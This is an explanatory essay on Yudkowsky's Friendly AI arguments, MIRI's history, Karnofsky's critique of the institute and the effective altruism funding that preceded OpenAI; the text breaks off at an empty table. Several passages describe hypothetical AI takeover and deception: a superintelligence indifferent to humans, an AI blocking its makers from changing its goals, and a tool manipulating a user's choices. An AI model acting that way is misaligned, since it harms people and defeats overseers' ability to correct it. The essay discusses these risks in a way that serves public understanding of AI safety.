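# From Friendly AI to OpenAI: Yudkowsky, effective altruism and the dispute over OpenAI's origins

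## Friendly AI and the institute founded to build it

Sam Altman, who founded the AI laboratory OpenAI in 2015 with Elon Musk and others, has said that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision" to start it. The dispute is over how far the ideas, money and people around Yudkowsky's institute and the effective altruism movement led to OpenAI, and whether its founders would have started it anyway for their own reasons.

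Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is an intellect far above the best human minds in nearly every field. A hard takeoff would be a jump from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within days or months, too fast for people to correct mistakes. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently ruining humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the idea, and Yudkowsky was already citing it in 2001. Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for a very powerful AI designed so that its goals reliably benefit humanity. The rationalists are the community that formed around Yudkowsky's writing and the website LessWrong. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time.

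### From hurrying superintelligence to fearing it

Yudkowsky, born in Chicago in 1979, left school in eighth grade because of ill health and taught himself from then on. As a young man he wrote about AI on the Extropian mailing list, an email forum for people who expected technology to free humanity from ageing, scarcity and death. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. (On such forums, the Singularity means the point at which minds smarter than human ones appear and nobody can predict what follows.) The institute was founded to speed up AI and did not yet focus on safety.

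Yudkowsky's hurry rested on a belief about morality. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) admitted that at sixteen he made "one hell of a huge philosophical blunder" and concluded that a good AI needed no special design. He thought he only had to build a powerful self-improving system and let it run. He did not acknowledge the problem until he was twenty, between September 1999 and September 2000, close to the institute's founding.

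Within about a year, the institute had publicly changed its account of why it existed. In the spring of 2001, Yudkowsky (2001) sent the Extropian list an "open commentary" version of a book-length text on how to make an AI benevolent. The institute launched the finished version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, on 15 June. It gave the institute's reason for existing as the belief that Friendly AI is the best technological challenge to confront first (Yudkowsky, 2001).

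Yudkowsky was still an optimist after his first change of mind. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a second, harder one in late 2002, when he looked back over six years of plans, saw that he had never really revised them, and had to tell himself, "I don't know how to do this yet." Until then, he wrote, he had believed that if humanity survived long enough to reach the Singularity, the result would be too intelligent to go wrong. Even after he took up Friendly AI, he felt about failure roughly as a teenager without a seat belt feels about car crashes. The institute's well-known caution owes more to this second change than to the first.

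### The argument for Friendly AI

*What is Friendly AI?* (2001), an article for newcomers, defines Friendly AI most plainly, as an AI whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity. Over several years, Yudkowsky developed an argument for why people would have to work to achieve this, when a very intelligent machine might simply see what is right. The argument makes four claims.

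The argument for Friendly AI starts from the premise that intelligence does not bring good goals with it. People expect otherwise because the only powerful intelligences their ancestors met were other humans. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft of the chapter published in 2008 as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, illustrates this habit with old pulp magazine covers on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist never asked what a giant insect would find attractive, and unknowingly gave a human desire to a creature with a wholly different evolutionary history.

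Human beings can get away with assuming that other people's minds work like their own because they share a biology. If a complex adaptation needs ten genes and each gene is present in only half the population, only one individual in 1,024 will have the full set. Complex machinery, including the machinery of emotion, therefore has to be nearly universal within a sexually reproducing species. An AI does not belong to the species, so it need not share that machinery. Yudkowsky's map of possible minds places all of humanity inside one tiny circle, and he argues that two AI designs could differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia.

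This undermines the usual fears about AI as much as the usual hopes. In 2001 Yudkowsky argued at length that an AI would not be selfish, resentful or rebellious, since those too are evolved traits. He later described the danger as indifference. A superintelligence with some arbitrary goal would not hate people, but, in the best-known line of the 2006 draft, "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else." Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute in the early 2010s, later generalized the point with Bostrom in *Why We Need Friendly AI*. They argued that a machine with almost any final goal, even proving the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers, would seek resources that people need to live.

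In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed something close to training machines to want people to be happy. Simple machines would learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and the result would be wired into more powerful machines as their basic motive. Yudkowsky's reply in the same 2006 draft relies on a story about the US Army. In the story, researchers trained a neural network (a program that learns from examples) on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. It then sorted another 100 photographs perfectly, but at the Pentagon it did no better than chance. All the tank pictures came from cloudy days and all the forest pictures from sunny ones, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

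Yudkowsky warns that the tank story may be apocryphal, but his argument depends mainly on how an AI's circumstances change as it grows stronger. A weak AI can produce smiling faces only by doing what people like, so it passes every test. Once it is far stronger than its makers, it might satisfy the same learned category by covering the galaxy in microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard answered that the tank story does not carry over to reinforcement learning (training by reward) in general, and that he had already replaced the proposal in 2004 with a two-layer design in which people's expressions of agreement help to teach the machine what counts as happiness. Yudkowsky's objection still applies to any goal that a machine learns from examples and that people can check only while the machine is weak.

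If AI developed slowly, people could find and fix such errors, so the argument depends heavily on the second claim, that self-improvement may be fast. This claim goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would design an even better one, and that the process would repeat in an "intelligence explosion". An AI could rewrite the system it uses to invent things, while humans still learn and invent with much the same brains they had ten thousand years ago.

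To show how sudden this might be, Yudkowsky compared it with Enrico Fermi's first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. A reactor's behavior depends on *k*, the average number of further fissions that one fission causes. Physicists added uranium and graphite slowly, layer by layer, and nothing dramatic happened until *k* passed 1. For an AI, *k* is the average number of further improvements that one improvement sets off, and a small difference in *k* can determine whether the improvements die out or keep multiplying. If *k* is 0.9994, a single improvement leads to a chain of about 1,700 before the process stops. If *k* is 1.0006, the number of improvements in each round doubles roughly every 1,150 rounds and goes on doubling.

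The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that AI would improve itself quickly. A round in a reactor takes a tiny fraction of a second, while nobody knew how long a round of AI self-improvement would take. If each one needed new hardware or months of experiments, 1,150 rounds would take a long time. The value of *k* could also fall if the easy improvements ran out first. Yudkowsky wrote that he could not make a precise calculation from a confirmed theory, but that sharp jumps seemed to him the most probable outcome. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, disagreed with him at length. He expected gains in AI to spread through the whole economy rather than accumulate in one project. Neither persuaded the other, and the institute later published their exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

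Yudkowsky also argued in 2001 for preparing for a hard takeoff even if one doubts it will happen. A cautious accountant planning a toll bridge might assume half the expected traffic, but a cautious engineer would assume ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy lorries. Yudkowsky wanted AI designers to be cautious in the engineer's way and assume that the AI goes from takeoff to superintelligence in "weeks or hours", that it can hide bad intentions, and that its programmers have made basic philosophical mistakes. A design that survives all this will also survive a milder future. He also compared the number of lives at risk. A few million lives would depend on an AI in charge of traffic and billions on a superintelligence, so by strict arithmetic a 0.1% chance of a superintelligence deserves as much attention as the certainty of a traffic AI. He said he was not a strict arithmetical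 utilitarian, but thought the comparison made a valid point about the stakes.

Yudkowsky's third claim, which he based on the speed of self-improvement, was that the first superintelligence may settle the future, even if its makers did not intend it to. The first AI to pass some threshold of self-improvement would be too far ahead to catch by the time a rival arrived, much as *Homo sapiens* ended up with all the technology on Earth by getting there slightly before related species. In the 2006 draft he sketched one way an AI could gain physical power. In about a week, it works out how proteins fold, has laboratories make some to order and send them by courier, and uses them to build machines that rearrange matter atom by atom. He labelled the scenario as imagined. The general worry does not depend on this scenario, but it does require some route of this kind to exist, and this is probably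 the claim with the least evidence.

The last claim, which follows from the others, is that the goals must be right before anyone switches the machine on. If an AI is cleverer than its programmers and does not want them to change its goals, it will probably be able to stop them. A table of assumptions in the 2001 text lists the idea that someone can always shut down the first version beside the assumption Yudkowsky wanted designers to work with, "Get it right the first time".

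Yudkowsky distinguished three problems in building a Friendly AI: getting it to make a particular decision correctly, getting it to learn what counts as a good decision, and getting it to *want* to learn that. He put most of his effort into the last, because an AI that wants to find out what is right can recover from its programmers' errors about everything else. He did not think the programmers had to write down a complete list of good deeds.

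Yudkowsky's estimate of how hard Friendliness would be to achieve rose steeply. In 2001 he expected that even a reckless project would need at most a tenth as many programmer-hours for Friendliness as for the rest of the AI. Three years later he said "the hard part" was designing a goal that stays fixed while the AI rewrites itself and does not wipe out the human species along the way. He called wiping out the human species the easier problem, and one way he listed to solve it was to try out designs until something works, without necessarily knowing why, and bolt the pieces together.

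### Coherent extrapolated volition

Even if someone learned how to give a superintelligence exactly the goal they chose, they would still have to decide what that goal should be. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed an answer called coherent extrapolated volition, which he explained with an example about a man called Fred.

Fred is looking at two boxes, A and B, one of which contains a diamond. He wants the diamond, guesses that it is in A, and asks for A. A helper who knows that the diamond is in B would not help Fred by handing him A, even though he asked for it. Fred wanted "the box containing the diamond", and he asked for A only because he was wrong about where the diamond was. Yudkowsky uses *decision* for what Fred asks for, box A, and *volition* for what he would ask for if he knew where the diamond was, box B. To *extrapolate* Fred's volition is to work it out from his decision.

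That step is short, and Fred would agree at once if someone opened the boxes. Yudkowsky then makes the step longer by supposing that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and must say what the code of a Friendly AI should look like. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and by then he might hold views that would shock his present self. His present wishes still have some bearing, however. He does not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he would not want anyone to turn the solar system into paperclips.

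An AI built to this plan would extrapolate everyone's wishes in the same way. Its goal would be whatever humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together. It would act where many people's extrapolated wishes agreed and hold back where they diverged. The strength of people's wishes would count as well as their numbers, so a weak and confused preference among 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and settled one among 10%. Preventing something would require less agreement than making something happen. If the wishes were too chaotic to combine, the AI was to call a programmer or shut itself down, so that the attempt would fail visibly and harmlessly.

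Yudkowsky wrote that the programmers are "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He also wanted to remove any reason for people to fight over who builds the first AI. He tested the proposal on the hardest case he could think of, a team of al-Qaeda programmers who are skilled and honest enough to fear their own mistakes, and asked what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was writing a superintelligence. They could not tell him to follow the Qur'an, because he would refuse, but they could tell him to distrust his present opinions, to ask what he would think if he knew more, and to include the whole world in the question. Yudkowsky concluded that both sides should follow this advice, since each would want the other to.

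It is unclear whether the idea would work. The essay is best read as a proposal about whose wishes should count, since most of the engineering is missing. Somebody would have to define "knew more" and "grown up further" in code, and Yudkowsky conceded that different definitions might lead to different futures. He considered adding a Last Judge, one broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He worried about that too, since a person from 1800 shown the America of 2000 might well have said no. He left the question open, noted that part of the essay had become obsolete within two days of his writing it, and said he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

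### What the argument implied for practice

In 2001 Yudkowsky rejected the idea of stopping people from building AI, and his reasons explain why an institute so afraid of AI meant to build one. The computer scientist Bill Joy had called on humanity to relinquish dangerous technologies, and Yudkowsky replied that there is no "we" that could do so. If some countries banned AI research, he argued, computers would still get cheaper, and the work would move to countries that ignored the ban, then to small groups, and finally to a lone hacker in a basement. He also thought that people who cannot bear any risk end up choosing badly. They may prefer a plan with a 5% chance of avoiding danger altogether and a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk of extinction, or about 86% overall, to a plan that openly accepts a 20% risk.

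Yudkowsky was also critical of regulation. He argued that legislators would demand that AIs have unbreakable laws of obedience, because such laws sound reassuring, and that no court could check whether a programmer had understood the problem. He recommended "selective support", which meant choosing a technology one likes and trying to accelerate it.

If only the first superintelligence matters, one group can in principle do all the necessary work without first winning over the public or the rest of the field. In the 2006 draft, Yudkowsky counted this as a great advantage, because a hundred million dollars is hard to raise but far easier to get than worldwide political change. The group would have to be small, able and frightened of its own errors. Rival projects would be dangerous because, once computing power became so plentiful that brute-force methods worked as well as careful design,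 any project that skipped the safety work would finish first. Yudkowsky guessed that humanity might survive ten leading projects in that situation but not a hundred.

Yudkowsky thought theory had to come before building. In the 2006 draft, he compared AI researchers to alchemists, who knew why they wanted gold but not why a given recipe should produce it. Civil engineers can promise that a bridge will carry thirty tons because they choose a design they understand. Yudkowsky feared that researchers would build AI the way evolution produced humans, by accumulating whatever worked, and then call it friendly because of a vague hope.

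Yudkowsky's reasoning also implies caution about publishing, although the early texts only partly draw that conclusion. In 2001 he spoke of spreading the institute's ideas about Friendliness as widely as possible and evangelising other projects. But by his reasoning, publishing findings about how to make machines intelligent helps careless groups more than careful ones, because careless groups need nothing else, while careful groups must also solve the harder problem of Friendliness. Cheaper computers have the same effect, and in 2004 he wrote that more computing power "helps not at all" with Friendly AI.

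### The objection from working systems

The most telling early criticism came from Shane Legg, one of the few researchers who took AGI seriously, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010. In a comment under Yudkowsky's 2008 post, Legg made two arguments against solving Friendliness before building AGI. The first was that anyone who works on safety without a concrete AGI design will probably miss important things. The second was that the safety problem will take longer to solve than the first powerful AGI will take to build, so the careful group is unlikely to finish first, and if it doesn't, its work will probably not affect what happens to humanity.

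Yudkowsky answered that the two problems are the same. He argued that Friendly AI research is AGI research that rules out large parts of the solution space as unstable, and that nobody can add good behaviour later as a separate module. By then he had worked out a few basic problems and had watched AGI researchers press on without understanding even those, always with the excuse that somebody else would otherwise get there first. He wrote that one has to forget about rivals and time pressure to see what the problem requires. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, argued more sharply that speed is useless to a group that cannot tell whether its plan will end well.

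Legg was not satisfied. He replied that the institute was one small group among many, attempting a harder version of the task using fewer of the available methods.

Legg has turned out to be right about the order of events. The powerful systems of the 2020s were built without a theory of Friendliness to guide them. They are large neural networks, which the 2006 draft had cited as an example of wishful thinking among early researchers. In response, the institute announced in January 2024 that it had moved its priorities to policy and public communication, and it called for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans.

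But in the same draft Yudkowsky also described researchers who build an intelligent program by accumulating things that work, without deeply understanding the result, which is a fair description of how the networks came about. His reply to Legg is a good reason for a careful person not to build a dangerous machine, but it was always a weak reason to expect that theory alone would produce a safe one in time. He never gave a schedule on which the institute would finish first.

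### LessWrong, donors and a new name

In 2005 the institute began operating in Silicon Valley. Its most important donor there was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, who also helped fund the Singularity Summit, a public conference the institute ran from 2006. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, later became a donor too. Their donations kept the institute running on a modest scale. In 2011 its offices were four apartments in downtown Berkeley, and it never raised anywhere near the hundred million dollars that Yudkowsky had given as an example of a worthwhile fundraising goal.

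Its reach came mostly from Yudkowsky's writing, little of which was about AI. Between 2006 and 2009 he and Hanson were the main contributors to *Overcoming Bias*, a blog sponsored by Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Early in 2009 he started LessWrong, a blog open to many writers whose stated subject was how people can learn to reason better. His posts on the two sites deal with probability, evolutionary biology, philosophy and the ways people fool themselves. The institute later published more than 300 of them as the e-book *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*.

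Yudkowsky warned in 2006 that nothing about AI was as dangerous as people's readiness to believe they had grasped the subject before they really had. The argument for Friendly AI is also demanding, because it concerns a machine that did not exist, cannot draw on statistics of past disasters, and goes against instinct at nearly every step. Yudkowsky told readers of the 2006 chapter to study his companion chapter on cognitive biases before continuing. LessWrong offered similar preparation to a larger public and attracted people who found the argument convincing, or at least worth debating. These were the rationalists, and many of those who later carried the institute's ideas elsewhere came from among them.

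By 2010 the institute had a wider circle of researchers and presented itself differently to the public. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gave the institute's aim as "to reduce the risk of a catastrophe resulting from an intelligence explosion". Ten years earlier its aim had been to hasten the arrival of superintelligence. In December 2012 it sold its name, web domain and the Singularity Summit to Singularity University, an unrelated educational venture, and in January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

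The method had changed little since the quarrel with Legg. In October 2013 Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser explained their plans to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had published a long criticism of the institute the year before. They wanted to bring together people who could "plot all the theoretical problems between here and there" and find the money to pay them, according to the transcript in Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). They would recruit through research workshops and leave as much of the community-building as possible to a sister organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality. Yudkowsky himself next planned to describe a set of open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as he could, perhaps in a first draft on Facebook.

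## How effective altruists came to fund work on AI risk

Holden Karnofsky worked in charity evaluation before he turned to AI risk. He and Elie Hassenfeld were working at a hedge fund when they tried to find out where their donations would do the most good, and they found that charities could rarely tell them. In 2007 they started GiveWell, which looks for charities with strong evidence that they save or improve many lives per dollar, such as those that hand out bed nets to prevent malaria.

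Effective altruism grew partly out of GiveWell and partly out of Oxford. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can there in 2009. Its members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the charities they think most effective. The moral case for the pledge draws heavily on Peter Singer, who had argued since 1972 that people in rich countries should give far more to the world's poor. In 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours, named after the number of working hours in a typical career, to advise people on jobs that do good. Late that year the Oxford groups chose "effective altruism" as part of the name for their umbrella organisation.

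GiveWell and Giving What We Can both began with global poverty, and AI risk came into effective altruism mainly through the rationalists and through Bostrom's work at Oxford. Karnofsky met some of the rationalists in 2007, among them Michael Vassar, later the Singularity Institute's president, and the researcher Carl Shulman. In his 2016 memoir for Open Philanthropy, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, he calls them "pre-effective-altruists" because the term "effective altruist" did not exist yet and altruism did not seem to him to be their main concern. He remembered charity as a rare subject on LessWrong before mid-2010, when someone posted an article in favour of giving generously and effectively. A contest for the best article on efficient charity followed later that year. His memory is a little unfair to Yudkowsky, who had written LessWrong posts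 in 2009 about giving money where it does the most good.

The rationalists gave effective altruism a cause and an argument for putting it first. They pointed Karnofsky to Bostrom's short essay *Astronomical Waste*, which argues that so many people could live in the future that a utilitarian should care above all about reducing existential risk. They also brought a habit of writing out their reasons at length and putting probabilities on them, and later supplied some donors and staff. The pledge, the research on poverty and the insistence on measured results did not come from the rationalists, and Karnofsky thought their lack of measured results was their great weakness.

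He was never simply dismissive, though. In June 2010 he wrote on the GiveWell (2010) blog that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed it off. He planned to attend that year's Singularity Summit but did not think the Singularity Institute was a good place to donate.

### Karnofsky's case against the institute

GiveWell's readers kept asking it to evaluate the institute. For years GiveWell could decline because it covered only fields such as international aid, but in 2011 it started GiveWell Labs, which was open to any kind of giving and later became Open Philanthropy. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, posted on LessWrong in May 2012, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell still would not recommend the institute. He made three objections to the institute's argument and several to the institute itself. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser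 each published a reply that summer.

Karnofsky's first objection was that an AI built to be Friendly would still be extraordinarily dangerous. He imagined the institute writing a formal argument that its AI was safe, having 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people check it, and then switching the AI on. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%. He borrowed a comparison with cryptography from Wei Dai, a LessWrong commenter. After decades of proving systems secure, cryptographers still find proofs that contain mistakes or prove the wrong thing. An AI could also have exactly the values its makers intended, he wrote, and those values could be terrible. Or its values could be fine but its picture of the world wrong, in a way nobody noticed until the AI had already changed a great deal. The institute's plan allowed for only one try, and Karnofsky argued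 that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.

This is close to what Yudkowsky had been telling everyone else, and Muehlhauser said so, noting that the institute had never promised more than a better chance. Yudkowsky objected to Karnofsky's figure. He wrote that a proof that an AI's goals will survive when it rewrites itself does not make the AI safe, but that failure is certain without one. Most of the work, he said, lies in choosing the right thing to prove. He argued that people's values are complicated but not infinitely so, and asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that 100 careful experts would miss something. Karnofsky had admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure, and it is hard to see how either of them could have found one.

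### Tools and agents

Karnofsky's second objection, which drew the most attention, was that the institute had overlooked a safer kind of machine, such as Google Maps. Google Maps scores possible routes by distance and traffic and shows the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ask for another. The program isn't designed to get anyone to take its route, so it has no reason to trick the driver.

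Karnofsky held that a tool and an agent differ by one instruction. Both first calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool describes it to the user, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. Karnofsky believed that programmers can separate the calculation from the action in nearly all modern software, and he expected the same of AGI. He distinguished his tool, which has no goals of its own, from what the institute called an Oracle, an AI that has goals but that people confine to answering questions. He thought a tool could even help people work out how to build a Friendly agent, and would probably make the institute's earlier theory obsolete.

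He had already tried the idea on the institute's donor Jaan Tallinn, in a conversation published as Tallinn and Karnofsky (2011), and by 2012 he had answers ready for three common replies:

- To the reply that an AI which improves itself must become an agent, he answered that programmers could run the improvement for a set number of rounds and end up with a better tool.
- To the reply that a tool would have to act in order to gather data, he answered that it could recommend what to collect and leave the decision to people.
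- To the reply that somebody would build an agent anyway to get ahead of rivals, he answered that anyone so reckless would ignore Friendliness theory too. The remedy for that was security against reckless people.

Yudkowsky's reply focused on the calculation that tools and agents share. Karnofsky had sketched a program that goes through every possible action, predicts and scores the result, and reports the best one. Yudkowsky pointed out that Google Maps does not check every route, and that no program could check every possible plan for curing a disease. It would have to search cleverly, and he argued that this cleverness is what makes it dangerous. His example was the Rubik's Cube. Mathematicians took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. A machine that could outdo them would have to do original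 research and write new programs of its own, which is far more than finding a route requires.

He saw just as much trouble in having the tool explain itself. If a machine proposes a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, nobody can check the prediction by reading the sequence. Programmers might then tell the machine to prefer plans that people understand and accept, but it would then be choosing plans partly for their effect on the user's mind. A LessWrong commenter gave the example of a patient who asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The machine only displays information, as a tool should, but it predicts that the patient will commit suicide if told that death is certain. Since that would end the disease at no cost, the machine reports certain death.

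Yudkowsky also denied that the institute had been negligent. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good had all thought about intelligent machines without settling on tools as the answer, and the leading AI textbook discussed the risks for three and a half pages without mentioning the idea. Most software is also not a tool in Karnofsky's sense. A car's stability control acts without the driver's permission, and trading programs buy and sell in microseconds. He argued that whichever design turned out best, somebody would have to study in detail how each could go wrong, and that the institute existed to employ such people.

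Karnofsky and Yudkowsky kept arguing in the comments, where their disagreement narrowed to whether people could see why an advanced program makes the recommendations it does. Karnofsky expected they could, since programmers routinely build understandable displays for complicated software. Yudkowsky cited the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like. The entry blended 107 algorithms, and he thought anyone would struggle to say why it made a given prediction.

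Muehlhauser's best point was that teams have an incentive to build agents, because agents are useful. Even if the first six teams are careful enough to build only tools, the seventh may not be. Karnofsky's own scheme makes this worse, because if one programmer can turn an agent into a tool by replacing one instruction, another can turn it back. Something like this has since happened with chatbots. Those of the early 2020s were fairly close to Karnofsky's tool, and more general than most people in 2012 expected a tool to be, but companies soon gave the same models the means to act, because customers will pay for finished work. Karnofsky was right that very capable systems could start out as tools, but wrong to think that this would settle much of the argument about AI risk.

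### Was the institute preparing for the right future?

The third objection was that the institute was preparing for one very specific future. Specialised programs might change the world so much before AGI arrived that any theory written in 2012 would be useless. Karnofsky compared some of the institute's work to "trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use". He also doubted that people would build intelligence first and add good behaviour afterwards. As far as he knew, the engineers behind Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, could judge its intelligence only by whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give. Friendliness might likewise develop through ordinary engineering. He thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would end up looking meaningless or unimportant.

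Muehlhauser replied that the case needed far fewer assumptions than Karnofsky supposed, and did not even need a hard takeoff. He argued that machines will eventually do most tasks, they will not necessarily do what people want, research can improve the odds, and the research may take a long time. He added that computers might become powerful enough for AGI well before anyone wrote the software. Once somebody wrote it, people could go from one AI to ten billion as fast as they could copy the file onto existing machines. This argument is better than the one Karnofsky had attacked, but it shows only that somebody should study the problem. A reader could accept all of it without wanting to fund the Singularity Institute.

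### Doubts about the organisation

Karnofsky thought the institute was badly suited to its task even if its argument was right. It published little research for its size and spent most of its time on other things, such as LessWrong posts and rationality training. Its supporters seemed to think they reasoned better than other people, but he saw no impressive achievements to support this. The institute also had few endorsements from experts. Supporters cited Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but Karnofsky had watched both speak and had the impression that they disagreed with the institute's main views. In 2009, when its budget was $541,080, the institute had also lost $118,803 to theft.

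Muehlhauser, who had read a draft, told Karnofsky that the complaints were generally either correct or ones that the institute had not yet answered clearly in writing. He said that two former employees had taken the money, and that the institute had won judgments against both and had so far recovered several thousand dollars. At least three staff members now checked the accounts. On the shortage of research, he said that the institute first had to find donors and mathematicians who cared about the problem, which it did through LessWrong.

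Some supporters told Karnofsky that the stakes were so high that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. He rejected this as a form of "Pascal's Mugging", Yudkowsky's name for a puzzle in which a stranger asks for money and promises a reward, or threatens a harm, so enormous that paying seems justified however unlikely the story is. Yudkowsky also rejected the supporters' argument, because he thought the chance of AI changing everything was large.

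Although Karnofsky rejected the institute, he called reducing the risk of human extinction a relatively promising field for philanthropy and put it on the agenda for GiveWell Labs. He advised donors who cared about the cause to set money aside in a fund and wait for something better to support.

### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

Four years later, in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) announced that he had gone from a sceptic to an advocate of funding work on AI risk. The longer Open Philanthropy memoir published alongside it shows that he changed his mind because he had come to interpret experts' silence differently, not because of any new argument about Friendly AI.

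In 2012 Karnofsky had assumed that an important subject would have experts, and that they had heard the institute's case and ignored it because they knew what was wrong with it. His best guess was that they had something like the tool argument in mind. After GiveWell moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI and learned that their colleagues had no particular rebuttal. Most were uninterested in the question or afraid of looking unserious. When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it, since its message was so close to what the institute had been saying for years. Instead it won wide attention, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the leading AI textbook, agreed that giving machines the right goals was a real problem. Karnofsky saw no AI researcher use the tool argument against the book.

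He had also learned more about the technology. Reinforcement learning seemed to make agents easier to build than tools. Deep learning, which uses large neural networks, produced programs that people could hardly interpret, so he largely gave up the point he had defended against Yudkowsky in the comments. MIRI, as the institute now called itself, was also better run by then. A conversation with Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky in January 2014 helped persuade him that its staff did not rely on tiny probabilities.

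The memoir also describes a more general change in Karnofsky's thinking. He had once thought that people achieve little unless they can try something, see how it goes and adjust, but reading history weakened this belief. Bell Labs and Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto had made great advances with little competition or outside accountability, and Jeremy Bentham had reasoned his way to equal rights for women and the decriminalisation of homosexuality long before most people accepted either. Karnofsky began to take simple arguments with strange conclusions more seriously unless someone had found a flaw in them.

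The lack of a rebuttal from experts removes an argument against the institute, but it does not show that the institute was right, and Karnofsky was careful to say that the question remained open. The examples from history are weaker, since people remember Bentham partly because he turned out to be right. Karnofsky also disclosed that he shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute and now led Open Philanthropy's grants to effective altruist groups. He acknowledged that his social circle had played a minor part. But he had published his doubts in detail, and the reasons he gave for changing his mind mostly answer them.

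By his own account, he accepted only in early 2015 that the danger was real. Even then he was not sure that Open Philanthropy should spend money on it, partly because Elon Musk had just given so much that the field might no longer need help.

### Puerto Rico and Musk's ten million dollars

The Future of Life Institute, a small group founded in 2014 by the physicist Max Tegmark, Tallinn and three others, held a private conference on the future of AI in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. The group's review of the year, *2015* (Conn, 2015), put the attendance at about 80. Most sessions on the programme covered law, the economy and the prospects for human-level AI (Future of Life Institute, *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico*, 2015). But on the Sunday afternoon, Musk, Bostrom, Tallinn and the computer scientist Bart Selman spoke in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?"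 Yudkowsky and Shane Legg were on the panel, and one question on the programme was whether "friendly AI" was possible.

Ten years earlier only a tiny institute had used these terms, and now the founders of DeepMind were discussing them with university professors. Ilya Sutskever, who would co-found OpenAI with Musk that December, appears in the group photograph, but Sam Altman does not. The organisers excluded journalists and forbade anyone to share what a participant had said without permission, so the list of names proves that these people met, but not that anyone persuaded anyone else.

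The meeting led to an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". According to Bostrom's institute, FHI, Russell and Tegmark wrote the first draft with Daniel Dewey, who worked there. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which Tallinn also co-founded, reported that more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January. The signatories included Yudkowsky, Musk and all three founders of DeepMind. Even people who thought Yudkowsky was wrong about nearly everything could sign the letter, because it was so broad. Karnofsky did not treat it as an endorsement of Bostrom's book.

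Musk then promised $10 million for research. Conn wrote that he announced the gift at the end of the conference, and CSER (2015), which Musk advised, reported it on 15 January. He gave a reason much like Karnofsky's: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He said he agreed with them. He gave the money to the Future of Life Institute to distribute, rather than to MIRI.

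Applications opened on 22 January (Galef 2015, *January 2015 Newsletter*), and nearly 300 came in. On 1 July the institute named 37 winning teams, which would share about $7 million over up to three years. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar 2015) lists a MIRI project on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values, three projects on machines that learn what people want by watching them, and others on autonomous weapons and the economy. The institute kept the remaining $4 million of Musk's gift for later.

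Musk's share of this first round was capped at $6 million. Howie Lempel, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on global catastrophes, read the first applications with help from Dario Amodei, a technical adviser who later worked at OpenAI and then co-founded its rival Anthropic. They concluded that $6 million would leave good proposals unfunded, so Open Philanthropy paid for the rest of the round, adding $1,186,000. It was pleased with the winners but noticed that some strong applicants from leading institutions had withdrawn, perhaps because the organisers had advised people to ask for less than $100,000. It also noticed that few of the winning projects involved deep learning, which OpenAI would use to build all its important systems.

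### The money before December 2015

MIRI raised far smaller sums, including $1,237,557 in 2014. It had raised slightly more in 2013, but only because one donor gave about $525,000. MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) reports that donations grew by about 75% in 2013, which implies a little over $700,000 in 2012. Its summer 2015 fundraiser, the most successful it had run until then, raised $631,957 from 263 donors, according to its director Soares (2015).

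| Date | Funder | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
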